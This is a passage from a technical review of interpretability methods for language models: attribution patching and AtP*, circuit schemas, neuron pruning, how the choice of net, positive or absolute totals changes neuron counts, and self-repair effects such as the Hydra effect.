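The search builds a circuit starting from the output for the last token. Of the connections that lead into units already in the circuit, it repeatedly adds the one with the largest absolute score. It then removes any unit with no path connecting it to the input.

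Haklay and colleagues first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-agnostic ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this gain comes from how connections are counted. If a position-agnostic circuit includes a connection, it has to include it at every token, so one line in its diagram counts many times. The difference in the number of lines a person has to read may be much smaller.

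### Schemas for prompts of different length

All the prompts about wars have the same number of tokens, and the token at a given position has the same role in every prompt. In most datasets, the fifth token of one prompt has nothing to do with the fifth token of another, so averaging their scores is meaningless.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although they differ in length. For the two-name task, a schema written by hand divides a prompt as follows:

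When / Mary / and / John / went / to the store, / John / gave a drink / to

The score of a connection $e$ between two spans is

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in e} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x$ is the score on prompt $x$, and $e'$ runs over the token-level connections that the two spans contain. Both sums keep the signs of the scores, so scores can still cancel within a span such as "to the store" and between prompts. Schemas reduce only the cancellation between parts of a prompt with different roles.

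The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, since information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" therefore need separate schemas and circuits. A single schema with both names in one span could cover both prompts, but it would mix the signals that the task is about.

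Writing schemas takes knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. Claude did better when they also marked the tokens with high attribution scores. It then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as people had done, instead of putting all four into one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

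Across the tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones. Faithfulness here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top next token matched the model's. Larger circuits weren't always closer to the model, though. One test used sentences in which Llama 3 8B follows a gender stereotype and gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Some small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned as the circuits grew. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both the correct and the biased answer. If so, the model favors the biased answer only narrowly on these prompts, and a small circuit can easily favor the correct one instead.

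### Why AtP\* averages magnitudes over prompts

A study of a behaviour usually covers many prompts, and a unit may raise the output on some and lower it on others, so its signed estimates can cancel when averaged. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues averaged the absolute values in AtP\*, their 2024 improvement of attribution patching.

Their reason is that when positive and negative effects cancel, small errors in the estimates can hide a unit that matters. Suppose a unit's true effects on two prompts are 5 and −3, which average 1, and the estimates are 4 and −4. Both estimates are reasonable, but they average 0, which puts the unit at the bottom of the ranking. Averaging the magnitudes instead gives 4. This overestimates the true average, but a real patch will correct it, whereas nobody patches a unit at the bottom of the ranking.

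They plotted the cancellation ratio of units' true effects over 120 pairs of two-name prompts in Pythia models of several sizes and concluded that cancellation is frequent. They did not establish how many important units a signed average would miss.

Kramár and colleagues' own definition of a unit's true contribution still averages the signed effects and takes the absolute value only at the end. By that standard, a unit with effects of 5 and −5 on two prompts contributes nothing, although it strongly affects both. Averaging also hides rare effects. A head that changes the output by 12 on one of 120 prompts and by 0 on the rest has an average effect of 0.1, whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. Kramár and colleagues did see a few units that responded only to one particular name. Someone who wants to explain a single answer should look at the scores for that prompt.

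### Cancellation inside a single estimate

A unit's effects can also cancel at a single token in one prompt, because the unit affects the output both directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers.

Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through one later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

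GradDrop, one of the two changes in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once per layer and each time sets the gradient through that layer to zero. In the example, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.05 each. GradDrop adds the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one:

$$\frac{5 + 0 + 10 \times 0.05}{11} = 0.5$$

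The exact match is luck, but the neuron now has a score large enough to attract attention.

On a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

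The other change in AtP\* deals with saturation in attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient for its queries and keys is close to zero, even if a full replacement would redirect the head. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that, much as PEAP does. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. On a two-name prompt pair or a factual one, it guards against the most common misses among attention units.

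GradDrop takes more compute, since it needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less on a dataset. This kind of cancellation affects different units on different prompts, so averaging magnitudes over many prompts reduces the problem without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but plain attribution patching for neurons on a dataset.

### An upper limit on what the ranking missed

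Since patching every unit of a large model would take too long, Kramár and colleagues estimate how large a missed effect could be.

One method patches random groups of units, where each unit joins a group with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. A unit's effect is then roughly the average effect of the groups that contain it minus the average effect of the groups that don't. A statistical test uses the spread of these results to set an upper limit, with up to 99.9% confidence, on the effect of any unit outside the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. Patching more groups tightens the limit.

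The method assumes that the effects of the units in a group roughly add up. If pairs of units interact, the estimate for a unit is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. For example, if those interactions sum to 10 and $p$ is 1%, the error is 0.1. Small groups work better because the error is proportional to $p$.

The limit also applies only to units patched one at a time. If two neurons compensate for each other, patching either one alone may have almost no effect, so a low limit doesn't rule out a large effect from patching both.

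### What followed AtP\*

RelP (2025) replaced the gradient altogether. Zhang and Wang argued in June 2026 that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they correct only for curvature near the patched unit. This criticism fits the recomputed attention weights in AtP\*, but not GradDrop, which changes the gradient in later layers. Zhang and Wang's main comparison left out AtP\* because AtP\* works with different units, so the comparison doesn't show which correction is more accurate.

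Zhang and colleagues found in October 2026 that the errors of attribution patching often don't average out over examples. The method tends to underestimate the same units from one prompt to the next, so a larger dataset doesn't remove the error. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

If attribution patching makes similar errors across prompts, a researcher can estimate those errors from a few prompts and correct for them. Zhang and colleagues patched some heads on a few prompts, averaged each head's error, and added that average to the head's estimated effect over the whole dataset. For example, if attribution patching estimates a head's average effect as 2 but falls short by an average of 1 on the patched prompts, the corrected estimate is 3. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in another, although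 they corrected only 13 to 18% of the heads.

On the two-name task, however, the correction raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that the heads were measured on the prompts with the largest estimates, where errors may not be typical. The correction brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. It is worth testing such a correction on a few fresh prompts before using it.

These corrected averages measure more accurately how much a unit raises or lowers the output, but they are signed, so a unit with large opposite effects can still have an average of zero. The learned correction and the average of magnitudes solve different problems, and a careful analysis of a dataset would report both averages.

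### Whole blocks as units

The coarsest common way to sum scores is to treat an entire MLP block as one unit. *Query Circuits* (2025), for instance, follows earlier work in using whole MLP blocks and attention heads as the nodes of its circuits, partly because smaller units would mean far more connections to score.

But if a block is the smallest unit, a circuit has to include all of its neurons or none. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, tested how many of those neurons are unnecessary. They gave a mask $m$ to every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron, and replaced each unit's activation with a mixture:

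$$h = m \cdot h_{\text{original}} + (1 - m) \cdot h_{\text{second prompt}}$$

A mask of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a mask of 0 patches it completely. Training adjusted all the masks together, rewarding the circuit for matching the full model's predictions and for scoring the right answer above the alternatives, and penalizing it for every unit it kept. Afterwards each mask became 0 or 1, and removing a block also removed everything inside it.

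The table shows results for GPT-2 on the two-name task. Edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning search for connections between whole components, while DiscoGP also removes individual weights. Divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the full model's, and is 0 when they match exactly. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

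| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP hidden neurons removed | MLP outputs removed | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 6.687 | 93.1% |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 59.9% | 0.466 | 95.8% |

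(DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros instead of activations from a second prompt, so its figures aren't directly comparable.)

The circuits from Edge Pruning and the new method choose the right name about equally often, but the new circuit's divergence is almost three times as high. Removing the extra neurons preserved the choice between the two names but changed the rest of the model's predictions more. That is acceptable if the circuit is meant to explain only how the model picks "Mary" over "John", but not if it is meant to explain the model's whole prediction. The difference in divergence also varies by task. For pronouns that match a name's gender, the new circuit's divergence was 0.337 against 0.070 for Edge Pruning, while for the years of wars it was 0.048 against 0.044.

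Haider and colleagues counted a unit as removed only if it had lost all its connections, so an MLP block with a single remaining connection counted as 3,072 retained neurons. The zeros for the older methods therefore show that those methods couldn't remove neurons separately, not that they had found the neurons necessary. Measured by connections, Edge Pruning's circuit was slightly smaller. Edge Pruning removed 94.8% of connections, while the new method removed 93.7%, on the cautious assumption that all its remaining units are connected.

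Most of the gain at the level of neurons also came from removing whole blocks. The final circuit kept six of GPT-2's twelve MLP blocks. The other six contained 18,432 hidden neurons, about two thirds of the 27,129 removed. In the remaining blocks, the method removed 47% of the hidden neurons and only 20% of the outputs. Those outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the 59.9% of outputs removed is less informative about individual parts of the model than the 73.6% of hidden neurons removed.

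The circuit still has 9,735 hidden neurons, far too many to read one by one. The method divides each block into much smaller units than its predecessors did, but like them it doesn't distinguish between tokens. GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 2 blocks, 12 heads, 768 attention neurons, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 MLP outputs. One mask for each of these makes 55,464, and Haider and colleagues report 55,465 trained parameters, so a neuron must have the same mask at every token. The method also doesn't show which of the remaining units exchange information.

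The search took about six minutes and 6 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. It also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single graphics card. On a smaller Llama model, five runs with different random starts kept very similar heads and similar numbers of neurons in each layer. This is good evidence that the choice of heads and the number of neurons per layer are stable, but the runs may have kept different neurons within each layer.

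### When a coarse unit is the right one

A score for a whole block can mean either the sum of its neurons' separate scores or the effect of patching the entire block at once. The sum contains less information than the separate scores, but patching the block can provide information that they don't.

An output might equal the larger of two neurons' activations, $y = \max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 2$. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other activation is still 2, so the separate effects add up to 0. But ablating both lowers the output by 2. If the parts of a block can substitute for each other or work only in combination, the block is the right unit for measuring their effect, even if explaining that effect then requires a finer unit.

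An attention head's output has no privileged basis, so a score for the whole head is easier to defend than a ranking of its individual coordinates. A head can still be divided by function, as Kramár and colleagues do by scoring its queries, keys, values and output separately. These scores show whether the head matters because of which tokens it attends to or because of what it copies from them.

Coarse units are also useful for a first search. Patching each of GPT-2's 12 MLP blocks at each token of a 15-token prompt takes only 180 runs, so the search doesn't need gradients, which are unreliable for such large units. When there are too many coarse units to patch one by one, such as every layer at every token of a long prompt, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching them in groups and then searching within the groups that have the largest effects. In the ideal case, where only one of GPT-2's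 36,864 hidden MLP neurons at a token matters, a search that keeps splitting groups into three would find it in about 30 patches.

Effects within a group can cancel: if two units have effects of 5 and −5, the group's total is zero, and a group search may never test them separately. Group search is therefore better for finding groups worth examining than for ruling out the rest. Patching the units one at a time in a few groups with totals near zero would show how much the search misses. In experiments on heads and neurons, attribution patching found the important units with less computation than group search.

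Finally, it is better to report a coarse unit, such as a layer, when all of it can be removed. In the circuit for the years of wars, Haider and colleagues could remove layers 2 to 5 of GPT-2 entirely (counting from 0). Those layers contain 12,288 hidden MLP neurons, and listing them individually would add no information.

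## Cutting a list of neurons to a readable length

Besides adding scores together, one can shorten an explanation by keeping individual neurons but dropping most of them. The usual procedure ranks the neurons by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their scores add up to a fixed share of the total, often 90%. When some scores are positive and others negative, the total can be defined in at least three ways, and the choice can change the length of the list by a factor of several hundred.

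### Ninety percent of which total

Suppose a layer has 272 neurons. One scores 5, one scores 4, 100 score 0.1 each, and 170 score −0.1 each. The positive scores add up to 19 and the negative ones to −17.

| Total | Value | 90% of it | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net (signed sum) | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Positive scores only | 19 | 17.1 | 83 |
| Absolute values | 36 | 32.4 | 236 |

The top neuron's score of 5 already exceeds the net total. Reaching 90% of the positive total takes the two neurons with large scores, which contribute 9, and another 81 neurons, which together contribute 8.1. Reaching 90% of the absolute total takes the same two neurons and 234 with small scores of either sign.

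The absolute count measures how many neurons push the output in either direction, and the positive count measures how widely the support for it is spread. The net count is harder to interpret. It is the smallest number of supporting neurons whose scores cover the total left after positive and negative scores cancel, but these neurons are not necessarily the ones that produced that total. Ranking by size gives the shortest of many lists that fit. For example, any twenty of the neurons that score 0.1 also add up to 2, and the other positive scores (5 + 4 + 8 = 17) then exactly cancel the negative ones.

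### Oskin's counts for eighteen models

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much this choice matters in language models. The main model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, and Oskin trained it from scratch. The units are hidden MLP neurons and the individual channels of attention heads, which makes 46,080 units at each token. Each unit's score is its direct contribution to the predicted token:

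$$\kappa_u = a_u \,(c_u \cdot d)$$

Here $a_u$ is the unit's activation, $c_u$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and $d$ is the direction in the stream that raises the predicted token's raw score relative to the average token. This amounts to activation times gradient, ignoring all effects through later layers.

For 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the median counts were:

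| Total | Units needed for 90% | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive scores only | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute values | 23,971 | 52% |

The predictions and the scores are the same in all three rows. The counts differ so much because the negative contributions in this model are 20 times as large as the net total. The median ratio across eighteen models is seven. Supporting contributions still outweigh opposing ones, since if the net is 1 and the opposition is 7, the support must be 8. Oskin's abstract could suggest otherwise because it compares the opposing contributions with "the mass carrying" the prediction.

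Six of the eighteen models are Oskin's own, and the other twelve come from other groups. Among those twelve, the net count ranges from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394. Some examples:

| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |
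| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |

Larger models tend to need more units, but a smaller share of their total. Across the twelve models, the number of parameters varies by a factor of 56, while the net count varies by a factor of only 11.

### Removing units and keeping units

A unit's share of the total doesn't show whether the prediction depends on that unit, so Oskin also removed units from the model. When the top-ranked units were removed at the last token, the predicted token had changed in half of the cases after 32 removals and in nearly all cases after 128. Removing equally many random units changed it in at most 5% of cases. In the twelve outside models, the median number of top-ranked units that had to be removed to change the prediction ranged from 8 to 64.

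Oskin then looked for the point at which each prediction changes by removing the top unit, then the top two, and so on. The median was 13 units. The paper calls these units required, but the test shows only that removing them all together is enough to change the answer. Some may be irrelevant, and removing a different set might also change it. On 11 to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more units restored an answer that a smaller removal had changed.

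In the opposite test, Oskin kept a set of units, set every other unit at the last token to zero, let the kept units recompute their activations, and checked whether the model still predicted the same token. The search for a small set starts with the units from the removal test. It repeatedly finds the kept unit whose output has fallen most and restores the units that supply its input, until the model predicts the original token again. It then drops every unit that isn't needed for that prediction. The median set had 8 units.

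| Criterion | Median number of units | Predictions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 90% of the net total | 53 | 115 of 115 |
| Change the answer when removed | 13 | 73% |
| Give the same answer when kept alone | 8 | 115 of 150 |

Eight random units never reproduced the answer, and the eight highest-ranked units did so in only 7% of cases, so finding the small sets requires a search rather than just taking the top of the ranking. The sets also depend on the context. When Oskin kept the same units at a token in a different text, they produced the original answer only 7% of the time.

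Across the outside models, the median size of the set that changes the answer ranged from 6 to 34 units. The median size of the set that reproduces the answer ranged from 2 to 16, and was 2 in the two largest models. But the search succeeded on 47 of 60 predictions in Mistral 7B and 32 of 60 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the medians leave out the predictions where it failed. If those depend on more units, the typical set is larger than the reported 2.

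"Same answer" is also a weaker standard than faithfulness, because the model only has to rank the same token first, with any probability. Zeroing nearly everything makes this easier because it also removes the opposing contributions. In the example with 272 neurons, keeping only the top one would give an output of 5 instead of 2. Korznikov and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their small model, where faithfulness can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance.

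### The case for the net total

Oskin calls the absolute count wrong because it includes opposing contributions as part of the answer. To support using the net count instead, the paper compares three ways of ranking the units. For each, it divides the drop in the predicted token's raw score by the average change in the scores of all other tokens. A higher ratio means the damage was more specific to the answer.

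| Ranking | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed score | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| By absolute score | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| By activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

This is good evidence for keeping the sign when ranking neurons. Ranking by absolute value puts neurons that strongly lower the answer's score near the top, and removing one of them can raise that score.

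But the comparison is no evidence for using the net total rather than the positive total, because it doesn't test where to cut the list. The signed ranking is the same for both totals, and only the cutoff differs, falling after 53 units or after 11,974.

The cut depends heavily on units that aren't on the list. In the example with 272 neurons, the positive scores can stay fixed while the number of neurons that score −0.1 changes:

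| Neurons that score −0.1 | Net total | Neurons needed for 90% of the net |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 83 |
| 20 | 17 | 65 |
| 100 | 9 | 2 |
| 170 | 2 | 1 |

Support for the output is as widespread in the last row as in the first. With 189 negative neurons, the net would be 0.1, and any single supporting neuron would "account for" the output. With 191, the net would be negative and the count would be meaningless.

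In Oskin's main model, the opposition is 20 times the net, so the support is about 21 times the net. The 53 units therefore supply roughly 0.9/21, or 4%, of all the support. The count hardly depends on the 90% threshold, which Oskin presents as reassuring. Lowering the threshold to 80% shortens the list by about a fifth, and raising it to 99% lengthens it by about the same amount. But those thresholds correspond to 3.8% and 4.7% of the support, so the count could hardly have changed much.

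In one of Oskin's training runs, a small net total made the count of units badly misleading. The run used the same architecture as the others with a different random start, and its model was about as good. Four attention channels in that model write nearly the same large values at every token. In a test on pairs of texts, the net count fell to one or two units, and the net total was negative on 39% of the pairs. After Oskin subtracted each unit's average contribution, the count rose to 94.

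Cancellation can't be the whole reason for the short lists, because models with little cancellation should then have long ones. OPT has the least cancellation of the twelve outside models and also the shortest list. Oskin trained a variant of the main model with ReLU, the kind of activation function OPT uses, and it also had less cancellation and a shorter list (32 units). The comparison is a little unfair, because ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, which leaves fewer units to count under any rule. But a few units in these models do have much larger scores than the rest.

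The interventions give a more direct verdict on the 53 units, and it is mixed. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 units lowered the answer's raw score by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining units made up for part of the loss (self-repair). On 27% of predictions, the answer survived the removal of every unit on the 90% list. And when Oskin kept only the units on that list, the result depended on the replacement value:

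| Replacement value | Answer changes when the listed units are removed | Answer survives when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average activation | 74% | 5% |
| Activation from another input | 75% | 3% |

So a list that reaches 90% of the net usually contains units the answer depends on, but it usually can't produce the answer by itself, partly because many of its units lose their inputs when everything else is removed. The smaller sets from the search work because the search puts those inputs back.

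Those smaller sets aren't unique either. Oskin ran the search again from a random starting set. It succeeded on 85% of predictions, against 89% for the original search, and found sets of the same median size, six units in this sample. The average overlap between the two results, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined, was 0.31. Two sets of six that share three units have an overlap of 0.33. A fifth of the pairs had no unit in common. This may also be why changing an answer takes more units than producing it, because if several sets can each produce the answer, removing one leaves the others. A diagram of eight units therefore shows one way the model can reach its answer, and a different search might have found another.

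### Dividing by a total that nearly cancels

The risk grows when a method repeatedly divides by a net total. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes a method that passes a score backward from the output to the input tokens. At each step, the method divides a unit's score among the units that feed it, in proportion to their signed contributions $r_i$. In the example with 272 neurons, the top neuron's share would be 5/2 = 250%, and a few such steps in a row would greatly inflate some scores.

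Their solution is a minimum size for the denominator:

$$\text{denominator} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) \cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; \beta \sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the denominator in the example is 0.8 × 36 = 28.8 instead of 2, and the top neuron's share falls to 17%. The shares no longer add up to 100%, so conservation is not exact when cancellation is heavy.

Chen and colleagues tested the ranking of tokens by deleting them from most to least important and in the reverse order. If the ranking is right, deleting the most important tokens first should lower the answer's probability faster. Without a minimum, the probability fell faster in that order on 53% of 15 short prompts, which is about chance. With any $\beta$ from 0.2 to 2, it did so on all 15, which is a large difference, though the sample is small.

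Oskin divides only once to get the 53 units, so errors can't build up in this way. The problem returns when Oskin traces what each unit's input depends on. For a third of the units in the main model, the incoming contributions add up to zero or less, so there is no positive total to take 90% of.

### What the opposing contributions may be doing

An explanation can reasonably omit the opposing contributions if they have little to do with the particular answer. Oskin tested several functions they might serve.

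Units with negative contributions might lower the scores of specific wrong answers. To test this, Oskin collected pairs of texts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions, and looked at the token that lost. In the main model, the negative contributions to that token were 0.96 times the positive ones. The ratio was 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random token. Removing the eight units that most opposed the losing token raised its score by only 0.3. In five other models, the losing token faced about the same opposition as other plausible tokens. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the opposition isn't specific to any one token.

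Much of it doesn't depend on the text either. In the main model, about three quarters of both the positive and negative contributions are constant, meaning a unit makes them on average at every token. The constant fraction is about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Chen and colleagues found something similar for attention heads. On the two-name task, heads in the first layer got high scores whether or not a name was repeated, but one later head that detects repetition lost 95% of its share when no name was repeated.

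The units left off the short list might store information for later tokens. Oskin kept only the short list at one token and compared the effect on the next 16 to 512 tokens with the effect of keeping equally many random units. Prediction loss rose by almost the same amount in both cases, and Oskin concludes that the other units mainly do something else. But both versions remove nearly all of the 46,080 units, so the increases would be almost equal even if those units did store information for later. The total increase from removing the units left off the short list is more relevant. Average prediction loss over the next 16 tokens rose by 0.09, which is small but not zero.

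Oskin favors the explanation that most units do maintenance, helping to carry information between layers and keep the residual stream organized. For each layer, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it. The predictable part of each layer's update had 74% of the update's length (about 55% in squared terms, the more common measure). When the map's output replaced a single layer's output, the model still predicted the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

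This shows that much of what a layer does is predictable, but the predictable part can still contribute to the answer. When Oskin replaced all the units at the last token with the maps, the model still gave the right token on a quarter of predictions. Oskin did not measure whether the opposing contributions are the predictable part of the update, so maintenance remains a plausible guess.

If the problem is contributions that are the same everywhere, subtracting each unit's average contribution before ranking is a more direct fix than dividing by the net. Oskin did this for the paired texts, and the lists still had tens of units. This is better evidence for short lists than the original count of 53, because a constant contribution can no longer make the net small by accident.

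### Other published circuit sizes

Oskin contrasts these counts with the thousands of units in some earlier work. The published sizes vary widely:

| Size | Units | What the circuit explains |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Whole attention heads | The two-name task in GPT-2 Small |
| 55, cut from 236 | Learned features | One prompt |
| About 100 | Learned features | A behaviour over a dataset |
| About 1,500 | Neurons | A behaviour over a dataset |
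| 12 (median) | Neurons | One prompt, in Korznikov and colleagues' small model |
| 53 (median) | Neurons and attention channels | One prediction, at the last token only |

A circuit for a dataset should be larger than a circuit for one prediction, because it has to include units that matter for only some of the prompts. In Oskin's outside models, 71 to 82% of the distinct units on the lists were listed for only one prediction. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of methods.

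The count also depends on which tokens are included. Oskin counts units only at the last token and lets the network compute normally at all earlier tokens, whereas the circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement include neurons at the subject. An attention channel on Oskin's list may carry information that hundreds of neurons computed at earlier tokens, but the count excludes those neurons.

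Oskin's scores also count only direct effects, so a neuron gets no credit for influencing the output through later neurons. When Oskin traced the listed units back to their own inputs at the same token, the median list grew from 53 to 736 units. In the twelve outside models, it grew to between 700 and 11,114 units, or 1 to 3% of the model. Direct scores also favour late layers. In the main model, the later half of the layers got about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 units from each half changed nearly the same share of predictions, 32% and 29%.

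Defining each attention head as one unit, instead of counting its 64 channels separately, reduces the count from 53 units to 24. This may be the better choice, since the channels have no privileged basis.

Finally, the circuits use different baselines. The 1,500 neurons come from tests that replace activations with their averages, while Korznikov and colleagues replace them with zeros. For Oskin's list, switching from averages to zeros lowered the share of surviving answers from 33% to 5%.

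### What to report with a count

Readers need to know which total a count refers to. The simplest way to tell them is to give the net, positive and absolute counts together, along with the cancellation ratio. If the opposition is 20 times the net, the ratio is 1 − 1/41 = 0.98, which means the net count depends on a small difference between large numbers.

Keeping a fixed share of the model has similar problems. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits that contain 5% of a model's connections. For variants of the two-name task in GPT-2, the faithfulness of these circuits ranged from −0.85 to 0.40, even on the kind of prompts used to find them. The paper therefore also plots faithfulness against circuit size, which lets readers choose their own cut and see whether a slightly longer list would have been much better.

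An author who wants to report a single number of neurons can define it by intervening on the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks neurons by signed RelP score and takes the smallest number of top neurons that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for subject-verb agreement. The 50% threshold is as arbitrary as any other, but it is based on the neurons' effect in the model, so cancellation among the scores can't shrink it.

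Sufficiency and necessity need separate figures, because one can be good while the other is poor. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, circuits of 20 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 on 14 of 16 prompts, but a completeness of 0.2 or better on only 11. Both figures also need a random control for comparison. In the same model, removing 11 random neurons left the answer's probability at 99.8% of its original value.

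The result can also depend on the measure of damage. Removing units shrinks the residual stream, and the normalization step before the output then rescales every token's score. Oskin therefore recommends the margin, which is the answer's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. In 39% of cases in GPT-2, a removal helped the answer according to either the raw score or the margin but hurt it according to the other.

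Readers also need to know which predictions the count covers. Oskin's lists are shorter when the model is more confident, so readers need the minimum probability of 0.3 to interpret the count. They also need the number of predictions on which the method failed or the count had no meaning. If the list came from a search, repeating the search from a different starting point shows how many of the listed units reappear.

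## Crediting neurons that act together

Every method of adding up or shortening a list of scores assumes that the scores are informative, but neurons can combine in ways that no list of single-neuron scores can describe, as in the earlier examples max(a, b) and a × b. The table compares these two networks when each neuron can be on (1) or off (0) and both are on for the input in question. If either neuron alone is turned off, max(a, b) stays at 1, while a × b drops to 0.

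| Neurons left on | Backup network, max(a, b) | Joint network, a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the backup network, ablating the neurons one at a time gives both a score of 0, the same as neurons with no connection to the output, yet removing both eliminates the entire output. In the joint network, removing either neuron lowers the output by 1, so the two scores add up to twice the output.

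The interaction between the neurons measures how far they are from simply adding up:

$$I = f(a, b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\text{neither})$$

Here $f$ is the output with only the listed neurons on. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the backup network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the joint network. It would be 0 if the output were a sum of separate contributions from the two neurons.

No choice of two scores can predict what the joint network produces from every set of neurons, because a and b would each need a score of 0, but the scores would have to add up to 1. Adding a separate score of 1 for the pair solves the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves general results of this kind for models that add up one term per input feature. When the true function multiplies features together, the total error over all subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. With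 a score for each group of features that belong together, the error can be zero. The number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the average error per subset can still be moderate when the total is large. For example, if an output of 1 needs all of ten neurons and each gets a score of 0.2, the predicted effect of removing a random subset is off by about 0.25 on average.

### Self-repair in language models

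Language models often resemble the backup network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance, its direct effect on the answer's raw score and its total effect, which ablation measures. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, ablating the layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input.

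Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's score. An earlier explanation for such backups was dropout, which switches off random units during training, but this model was trained without it.

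Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's raw score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, from almost none to enough that the model did better without the head.

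Much of this self-repair differs from the backup in max(a, b), where one unit takes over another's work. A later unit may instead partly cancel the first unit's contribution, as in the example that introduced GradDrop, so removing the first unit also removes the cancellation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. After the three heads that copy the right name to the output were ablated, two heads that normally work against copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

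A single neuron can also make up for part of a head's effect. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effect. In over 40% of these cases, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of that effect. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so a researcher can't reuse one list of backup neurons across prompts.

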